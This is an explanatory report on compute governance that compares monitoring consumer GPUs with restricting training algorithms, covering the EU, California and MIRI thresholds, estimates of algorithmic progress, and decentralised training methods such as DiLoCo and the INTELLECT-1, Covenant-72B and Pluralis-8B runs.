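# Monitoring Consumer GPUs or Restricting Training Algorithms: Two Ways to Enforce Compute Governance

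## What is compute governance, and where does this choice come from?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware needed to develop it. "Compute" means the chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. For example, a government might require a company to report a large training run, refuse a foreign buyer a licence for advanced chips, or send inspectors into a data centre. So far, governments have aimed such measures mostly at data centres and their specialised chips. They have largely left alone consumer GPUs, the graphics processors that the public buys for games and for home or office work.

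That division makes sense only while serious AI training needs a data centre. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, called algorithmic progress, and some are learning to split one training run across many distant machines. If ordinary graphics cards became enough to train models that governments consider dangerous, regulators would have to extend monitoring to consumer devices, restrict the training algorithms, or accept that they cannot control some AI development and prepare society for the results.

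### How to measure a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. The computer feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

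*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes two ways to estimate how much compute a training run uses. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the running time. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, while a single H100 would need nearly 800 years.

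The other method starts from the model. For the common kinds of language model the rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Each parameter costs about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the network produces its output, and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate gets harder for complex architectures, for instance models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

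### Why regulators chose compute

The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can best control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies produce it.

Large AI installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building with permits and a grid connection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also cite a public catalogue by the research organisation Epoch AI, which covers only large facilities and accounts for 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch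 could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. However, inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in, and finding the building would not show them what its chips are computing.

Excludability is the simplest property. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can easily copy them once they are published, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. They offer this as a reason to regulate hardware, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a government could keep training algorithms out of circulation.

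Compute is also easy to count because chips have known specifications. Research talent, by contrast, has no good measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An authority that watched those few factories could record new chips before they reached a customer.

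Compute governance matters because AI capability has depended heavily on compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing by a factor of 350 million, and developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to them leaves nearly all other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues' case for compute governance depends on this separation between AI chips and other hardware, and they recommended that governments exclude consumer hardware as far as possible. They added that the separation might not last, since nothing fundamental prevents a developer from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs. If the GPUs were in a dedicated cluster, they thought, the loss of performance might not deter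 a determined developer. The only version they judged technically infeasible in 2024 was training spread over a very large number of separate machines.

### Training thresholds and cluster thresholds

Laws and proposals set two kinds of numerical limit. A training threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, submit to monitoring, or not train at all. A cluster threshold is an amount of hardware, in one place or one network, above which the owner must register it or accept monitoring, whatever it is used for. An authority can use limits on hardware to enforce limits on training, because it can calculate how many days a cluster of known speed would take to reach a given total of FLOP.

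The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges it to do so for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

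California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, who must publish transparency reports about new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set thresholds for both training runs and computing clusters. It required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 has a cluster threshold.

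These rules depend heavily on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States under the revoked order, and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them or to discover an undeclared run. This may be tolerable for a handful of companies with well-known data centres, but it would be a poor basis for governing people with a few graphics cards each.

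### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, have proposed a far stricter scheme. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before working out how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

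The draft divides training runs into three bands. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs advance approval and on-site inspectors, and may use only methods from an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. That ceiling is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have been illegal under the draft. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

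Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100. Countries would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and house it in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the training bands. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a prohibited run on unregistered hardware would be possible but slow. They concede that detecting clusters may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

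The draft's definition of a cluster extends beyond a single building to include chips that their users have networked to perform a workload together. A few hundred gaming PCs that trained one model over home internet connections could therefore already count as a cluster, though inspectors might not be able to find them.

The draft also restricts some research, including work on more efficient training and on training methods that would let developers avoid monitored facilities. These restrictions set it apart from the threshold laws and from some other strict proposals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), for example, calls for hard caps on the compute used for both training and running AI, enforced through law and security features in specialised chips.

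### The argument from shrinking hardware

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but still argue for them. Their argument is below, followed by the questions that test each premise.

1. AI capability grows through more compute and through better algorithms, so a limit on one leaves capability free to grow through the other. (*How fast do better algorithms shrink the hardware that matters?*)
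2. Algorithms keep improving. On the estimate they use, the FLOP needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. (*How fast do better algorithms shrink the hardware that matters?*)
3. The smallest cluster worth watching therefore shrinks at the same rate, until widespread consumer computers become dangerous and watching data centres is no longer enough. (*Can home GPUs train a large model together?*)
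4. It is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it would work. (*How would consumer GPUs be monitored, and at what cost?*; *Have consumer graphics cards been restricted before?*; *What would monitoring do to privacy and civil liberties?*)
5. Governments must therefore stop the research that makes the algorithms better. (*How would restrictions on training algorithms work?*; *Would restricting algorithms violate freedom of speech and research?*; *Why is enforcement against decentralised training unclear?*)

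They have two supporting reasons that do not depend on a steady trend. A single discovery can bring years of progress at once, with little warning, and a different approach to AI might from the start need far less computation than today's neural networks.

The first premise is open to doubt. Sastry and colleagues point out that compute arguably drives much of algorithmic progress, because researchers need it to try new designs and to see which ones still work at scale. If so, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the case for a separate ban on research would be weaker. Few studies have directly examined the third premise from the enforcement side. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden hardware is the first task to become intractable as the threshold falls, but they leave consumer GPUs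 to further research.

The fifth step also does not follow directly from the fourth. Even if monitoring home computers is wrong and perhaps impossible, governments must restrict algorithms only if they cannot tolerate what people might train at home.

### Accepting the gap

The remaining option is to let the controls lapse for small amounts of compute and prepare for the capabilities that spread. Sastry and colleagues lean this way. They expect hardware and software progress to erode compute governance over time, so they see it as a way to influence when a capability spreads and to whom. Society would use the time gained to build defences, using the large, governable machines that remain more powerful than anything a hobbyist can assemble. They reason that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the strongest ones will still come from a few large developers whom a government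 can regulate.

Scher and colleagues reject this for the dangers they have in mind. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Others can eventually be defended against, but attackers may have months or years before the defences are ready. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. Absolute capability is therefore what matters in their argument, because a model that can help to kill millions of people is no less dangerous when a company somewhere owns a better one.

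This disagreement explains why supporters of compute thresholds want to move them in opposite directions. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that the rule would continue to cover only the leading models as training runs grow. MIRI's reasoning implies lowering the threshold, since each improvement in algorithms makes a run of fixed size more dangerous. The two plans are also hard to combine. A treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP would rule out most of the stronger new models that Sastry and colleagues hope to use to defend against weaker ones.

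## How fast do better algorithms shrink the hardware that matters?

To keep giving the same protection, a limit on hardware must fall as fast as the compute needed for a given capability. Published estimates of how much that compute shrinks each year range from a factor of about 1.6 to about 60. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single gaming card after almost ten years at the lowest estimate, and after about one year at the highest.

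### The shrinking threshold

At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. If a training run achieves half of that, 16 H100s supply

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

They take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where its ban begins. Both times double at 16-bit precision.

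Now suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, and 16 H100s could train it in 27 days instead of two years. To keep the run at two years, an authority would have to cut the limit at the same rate. If *r* is the yearly factor, the limit after *t* years is 16 / *r*^*t* H100-equivalents. The table gives the limits for factors of 3 and 6, converted into RTX 5090s, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025.

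| Years from now | Limit at 3× a year (H100-equivalents) | In RTX 5090s | Limit at 6× a year (H100-equivalents) | In RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 76 | 16 | 76 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 25 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.07 | a third of one |

The conversion uses NVIDIA's figures for dense 16-bit arithmetic, which are 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 and about 210 trillion for the RTX 5090. (Dense figures exclude a shortcut for networks with many zeros, which doubles the advertised number.) The conversion compares only arithmetic speed. A gaming card also has less memory than an H100 and much slower links to other cards, so 76 RTX 5090s would train a large model less well than 16 H100s.

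Hardware also gets cheaper as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing speed per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year and algorithms by 3×. Together, these cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. At that rate, a capability that required 16 H100s costing $500,000 in 2025 would require about $8,400 worth of hardware three years later. The paper concludes that a monitoring scheme must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

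### What the estimates measure

The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a language model's performance from its number of parameters, amount of training data and publication date. They attributed any improvement that parameters and data could not explain to better methods. Over the period, this came to a 22,000-fold gain.

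That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It omits post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. The estimate also has a very wide margin of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Ho, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho concedes that his statistical model treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic he cites, says correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

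A newer estimate from Ho and others is about 6× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, F:

C = *k* log F + *b*.

With a base-10 logarithm, *k* is the number of points a developer gains from ten times as much compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(Δ*b*/*k*). To estimate *k*, the researchers needed models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. They had only 12, all from Meta's Llama series, and this small sample causes most of the uncertainty in their result. Their 95 percent range for the yearly reduction in compute is 2× to 50×. As a check, they looked for models that matched an older model's score with less compute. This gave a median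 reduction of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×, and they call the method "quite unreliable".

Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's draft agreement, prefers the direct method. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the gain in the best achievable capability that better methods would bring if compute stayed constant. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Only catch-up progress is easy to observe. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that score, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year, and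 by 57× in his weighted average. Allowing for the weaknesses of the data and for other studies, he settled on 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

The slopes ranged from 2× a year to about 30,000×, depending on the score. One commenter argued that this spread alone made the method unreliable, and that the method started from models such as Grok 3, whose developer had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and a large Llama model, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, so they need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they run. Even so, the same commenter forecast a reduction by a factor of about 13 for the following year, and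 both Scher and the commenter considered 3× too low for catch-up progress.

Catch-up is the more relevant quantity for estimating what somebody could train on unmonitored hardware, but it includes help that a strict treaty would partly remove. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an example from Ho's essay, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody must first have trained the larger model. If a treaty stopped large training runs, small developers could still distill existing models, but no stronger ones would appear. Catch-up would probably be slower than in 2023–2025, when better models to learn from arrived every few months.

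### Do the gains reach small hardware?

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by experiment and found it wrong for the most important innovations.

They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains since the LSTM, an older type of network, multiply to 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. Even with estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total at small scale was under 100×, far below the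 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had found.

To look for the missing gains, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, and found that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352× gain. Better balancing the number of parameters against the amount of data gave another 3.7×. In total, they could explain a gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, and these two changes accounted for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time.

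Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms help large developers more than small ones, and that limiting compute might slow algorithmic progress, as Sastry and colleagues also suspected. If so, home hardware will become dangerous later than MIRI's argument suggests.

This conclusion needs care because what the researchers call "small" is very small. A single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about 10 seconds. Sixteen of them would take less than ten days to reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the researchers estimate a 3,360× gain. An unregistered cluster at the draft's limit could therefore already get most of the gains they describe. Their result is reassuring only about future innovations, and only if those need more compute than such a cluster can supply.

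The conclusions also extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out in his essay that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend five or six orders of magnitude higher. Ho and colleagues had looked for effects of scale in their 2024 data and judged them negligible, but Ho now thinks such data cannot reliably show them. He thinks both scale and better data matter, and his best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×.

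A simple model shows what is at stake. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas for capability C, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

C = A × T and C = min(A, T) × T.

Under the first formula, better algorithms help everyone in proportion. The second formula is an extreme case in which they help only while T is larger than A, so a developer with too little compute gains nothing from further discoveries. As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a fixed capability C therefore falls only as far as the square root of C. If the second formula were close to reality, the hardware limit would have a floor and would not have to shrink towards a single card.

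However, the same work offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up and so had reason to look for them. A cap on compute would reverse that incentive, and ambitious researchers would look for whatever works best on small machines. Nobody has data on how much they would find, because no such cap has existed.

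Better data also reduces the compute needed for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations at up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs by 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57× a year. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because a small network has little room for useless text. If so, this part of progress favours small hardware, and a rule that covered only training algorithms would miss it. The study left out distillation, synthetic data and post-training, and used fairly easy test questions, so 1.57× is probably too low for the models that worry regulators.

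The next table shows what each estimate would mean for the draft's hardware limit if the rate stayed constant and applied equally to small machines.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Years until 16 H100s shrink to one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 9.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
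| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores for a given amount of compute | 6 | 2.4 |
| Scher | Catch-up with existing capabilities, overall judgement | 20 | 1.4 |

The lowest figures come from controlled experiments that leave out much of modern training, while the highest come from real models and include the effects of distillation and any tuning to benchmarks. A planner could reasonably assume 3× to 10× a year, which gives two to four years, but the evidence does not rule out a much longer or shorter time.

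### Training a model and running one

A consumer GPU can run a model it could not have trained, because running a model takes only enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to produce one answer at a time.

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for the performance of the best models to become available on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. With parameters compressed to 4 bits each, an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion. Epoch compared the best open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) small enough to fit with the best models of any kind. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

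These data end in August 2025. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The calculation also assumed fairly short texts. Models that reason at length need more memory for their working notes, which leaves less for parameters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months since January 2026 for open-weight models of any size. Many of the largest open models do not fit on a gaming card, so this does not prove that the lag for home users has also shortened. Developers have kept releasing small models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model from April 2026, which is within Epoch's size limit for a single card.

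Training a model can take far more computing power than running it. Epoch counts Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model from April 2025, among the models that fit on one gaming card. Scher estimates that training it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 roughly 240 years at half its 16-bit speed.

Today, a person who wants last year's best capability at home downloads a model that has it. Neither monitoring consumer GPUs for training nor banning training algorithms would prevent this. Only the developer can prevent it, by not publishing the model's parameters, and nobody can recall the copies of a model that is already public. Training at home starts to matter when somebody wants a capability that no developer has released. That could happen if the leading companies stopped publishing their models, or if a treaty stopped them from training better ones.

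Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by 5× to 10× a year. It attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. These algorithmic gains let the same hardware run more copies of a model or run each copy for longer, and a limit on training compute has no direct effect on them.

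### Absolute and relative capability

Better algorithms help the largest developers too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown use this point to answer the fear that efficiency gains will put everyone on the same level. Suppose a company can use 10^26 FLOP and a hobbyist can use 10^22. If methods improve threefold a year, after one year each can do what used to take three times as much compute, and the company is still ahead by a factor of 10,000. At that rate the hobbyist needs 8.4 years to reach what the company can do now. At 6× a year it takes 5.1 years, and at 20× about three. By then the same improvements have let the company do more as well, even if it has bought no new chips.

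More developers can therefore reach any given level of capability over time, while the best models keep improving. The gap between large and small developers may even widen if large developers gain more from new algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, but it narrows if small developers can learn from the output of large models. The short lags in Epoch's data suggest that developers behind the frontier have stayed close to it, at least on benchmarks.

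Sastry and colleagues disagree with MIRI about whether that lead protects anyone, and the answer depends on the danger. Relative capability matters in computer security, so a defender with a better model may fix a program's weaknesses before an attacker with an older model can exploit them. But a novice who wants to make a dangerous pathogen needs only enough capability to succeed, however much better the defenders' models are.

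The case for controlling small hardware, or the algorithms that run on it, therefore depends on an absolute danger level, meaning a capability that nobody outside a controlled setting should be able to reach, however far ahead the leaders are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only slightly above the point where their ban begins.

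Uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model requires matters as much as uncertainty about the rate of progress. Suppose that compute requirements fall by 3× a year and that somebody with unmonitored hardware can train a model with 10^22 FLOP. If a dangerous model would take 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, that person could train it in a little over four years. At 10^26 FLOP the wait is more than eight years, and at 10^28 it is more than twelve. Each hundredfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by 4.2 years, or by 2.6 years if requirements fall by 6× a year.

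The level may also differ between fields. The revoked US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than its general one. Such a specialised model could become trainable on consumer hardware years before a comparably dangerous general model, so a single limit for all training would be too strict for general models or too loose for specialised ones.

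## Can home GPUs train a large model together?

One RTX 5090 running at half its 16-bit speed would take about three years to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 300 years to reach 10^24. Home hardware can therefore matter for training in the near future only if many owners combine their cards over internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Researchers have removed much of that obstacle since 2023, but the small memory of consumer cards is harder to get around. By mid-2026, the best-documented run that relied on such cards had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. A run over the internet had also produced a 72-billion-parameter model, but it used data-centre chips.

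### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, classify training runs by how many parties supply the hardware and how many places it is in. Traditionally, one party trains a model in one place, as xAI did with Grok 3. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates hardware at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute hardware from many places, and no central organisation has full control. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024. They know of no case where many parties put their hardware in one place.

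Large companies turn to distributed training mainly because of electricity. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, which is hard to obtain at a single site. These companies can link their data centres with dedicated optical fibre. Decentralised projects, whose founders want an alternative to models owned by a few large firms, have to use the public internet. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025.

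Kryś and colleagues found no training system that was fully decentralised. In every large run since, a company has still designed the model, written the software and operated some of the services. The company's role matters for deciding who is legally responsible.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to use many machines is data-parallel training. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and receives different examples. It uses them to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

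Averaging gradients at every step is far too slow over a home connection. A gradient for 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Training on a trillion tokens, with 8.4 million per step, takes about 119,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take six years. In practice it would take longer, because each machine must also receive the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for consumers, and calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way.

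### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training avoids most of these transfers. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All machines start the round with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own data for *H* steps, called local or inner steps. Machine *r* ends with slightly different parameters, *θ*_*r*.
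3. Each machine calculates how far it has moved, Δ_*r* = *θ* − *θ*_*r*.
4. The machines exchange these changes and average them. With *R* machines the average is Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_*R*) / *R*.
5. Every machine makes the same outer update, *θ*_new = *θ* − *α*Δ, and the next round begins from there.

The number *α* sets how far the shared model moves. If *α* is 1, the new model is the average of the local ones. DiLoCo also adds momentum to the outer update, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the next.

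The DiLoCo paper found that training could run for as many as 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. In the example above, exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the number of exchanges from 119,000 to 238 and the transfer time from six years to four and a half days.

The method works less well as the number of participants grows, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of the progress. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. This handicaps home users more than server owners, because it takes far more homes to supply the same computing power.

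Developers can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that cut the amount by a factor of more than 146. Each machine divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That comes to 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 for sending every number at 32 bits. Each machine kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to its changes in the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

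With this compression, the machines spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates after every 20 minutes of training. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, spent about 8.3 minutes exchanging updates after every 38 minutes of training. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the scale of decentralised training any time soon.

### The memory limit of consumer cards

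DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than running a finished model. In a common set-up, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages used to set the size of each update. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold about 2 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up space.

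By this estimate, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes and a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150. This is why each participant in the INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B runs contributed at least one server with eight data-centre chips.

An owner can move some of this data to the computer's main memory, which is cheaper but slower. For large models, that is not enough, and the participants must split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next machine. Long (2024), a researcher at the decentralised-training company Pluralis, points out in the essay *Decentralized Training Looms* that a single layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Training that layer takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. A 32-gigabyte card could hold two such layers, so one copy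 of the 80-layer model would need about 40 cards.

Splitting the model brings back the communication problem in another form. Machines can no longer go a few hundred steps between exchanges, because every piece of text must pass through all of them in order and the corrections must travel back in reverse. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate the transfer time for their own model. A passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token at 32 bits each, comes to 671 megabits. A 200-megabit-per-second link would take more than three seconds to send that to the next machine, while each machine's calculation takes about a third of a second.

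They solved this by restricting the output of every layer in the model so that about 51 numbers per token describe it completely. The machines sent only those numbers, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold, and the receiving machine can reconstruct the full output exactly. The restriction might have made the model worse, so they tested it on models with about a billion parameters. Over 10,000 steps, training went as well as in an ordinary centralised run.

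Larger models need less bandwidth per unit of computing when split this way. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the calculation on each one. However, larger models need more machines in the chain, and each transfer between machines adds a delay.

### What developers have trained so far

The table lists three runs whose developers have published details of the hardware.

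| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved servers at a time | Data-centre (H100) |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 over the run, up to 20 at a time | Data-centre (B200) |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time, plus the company's own | Gaming and workstation cards, and a minority of data-centre L40S cards |

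All three would have needed advance approval under MIRI's draft agreement, but none reached the 10^24 FLOP at which the agreement bans training. Covenant-72B used about half that much compute, or about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

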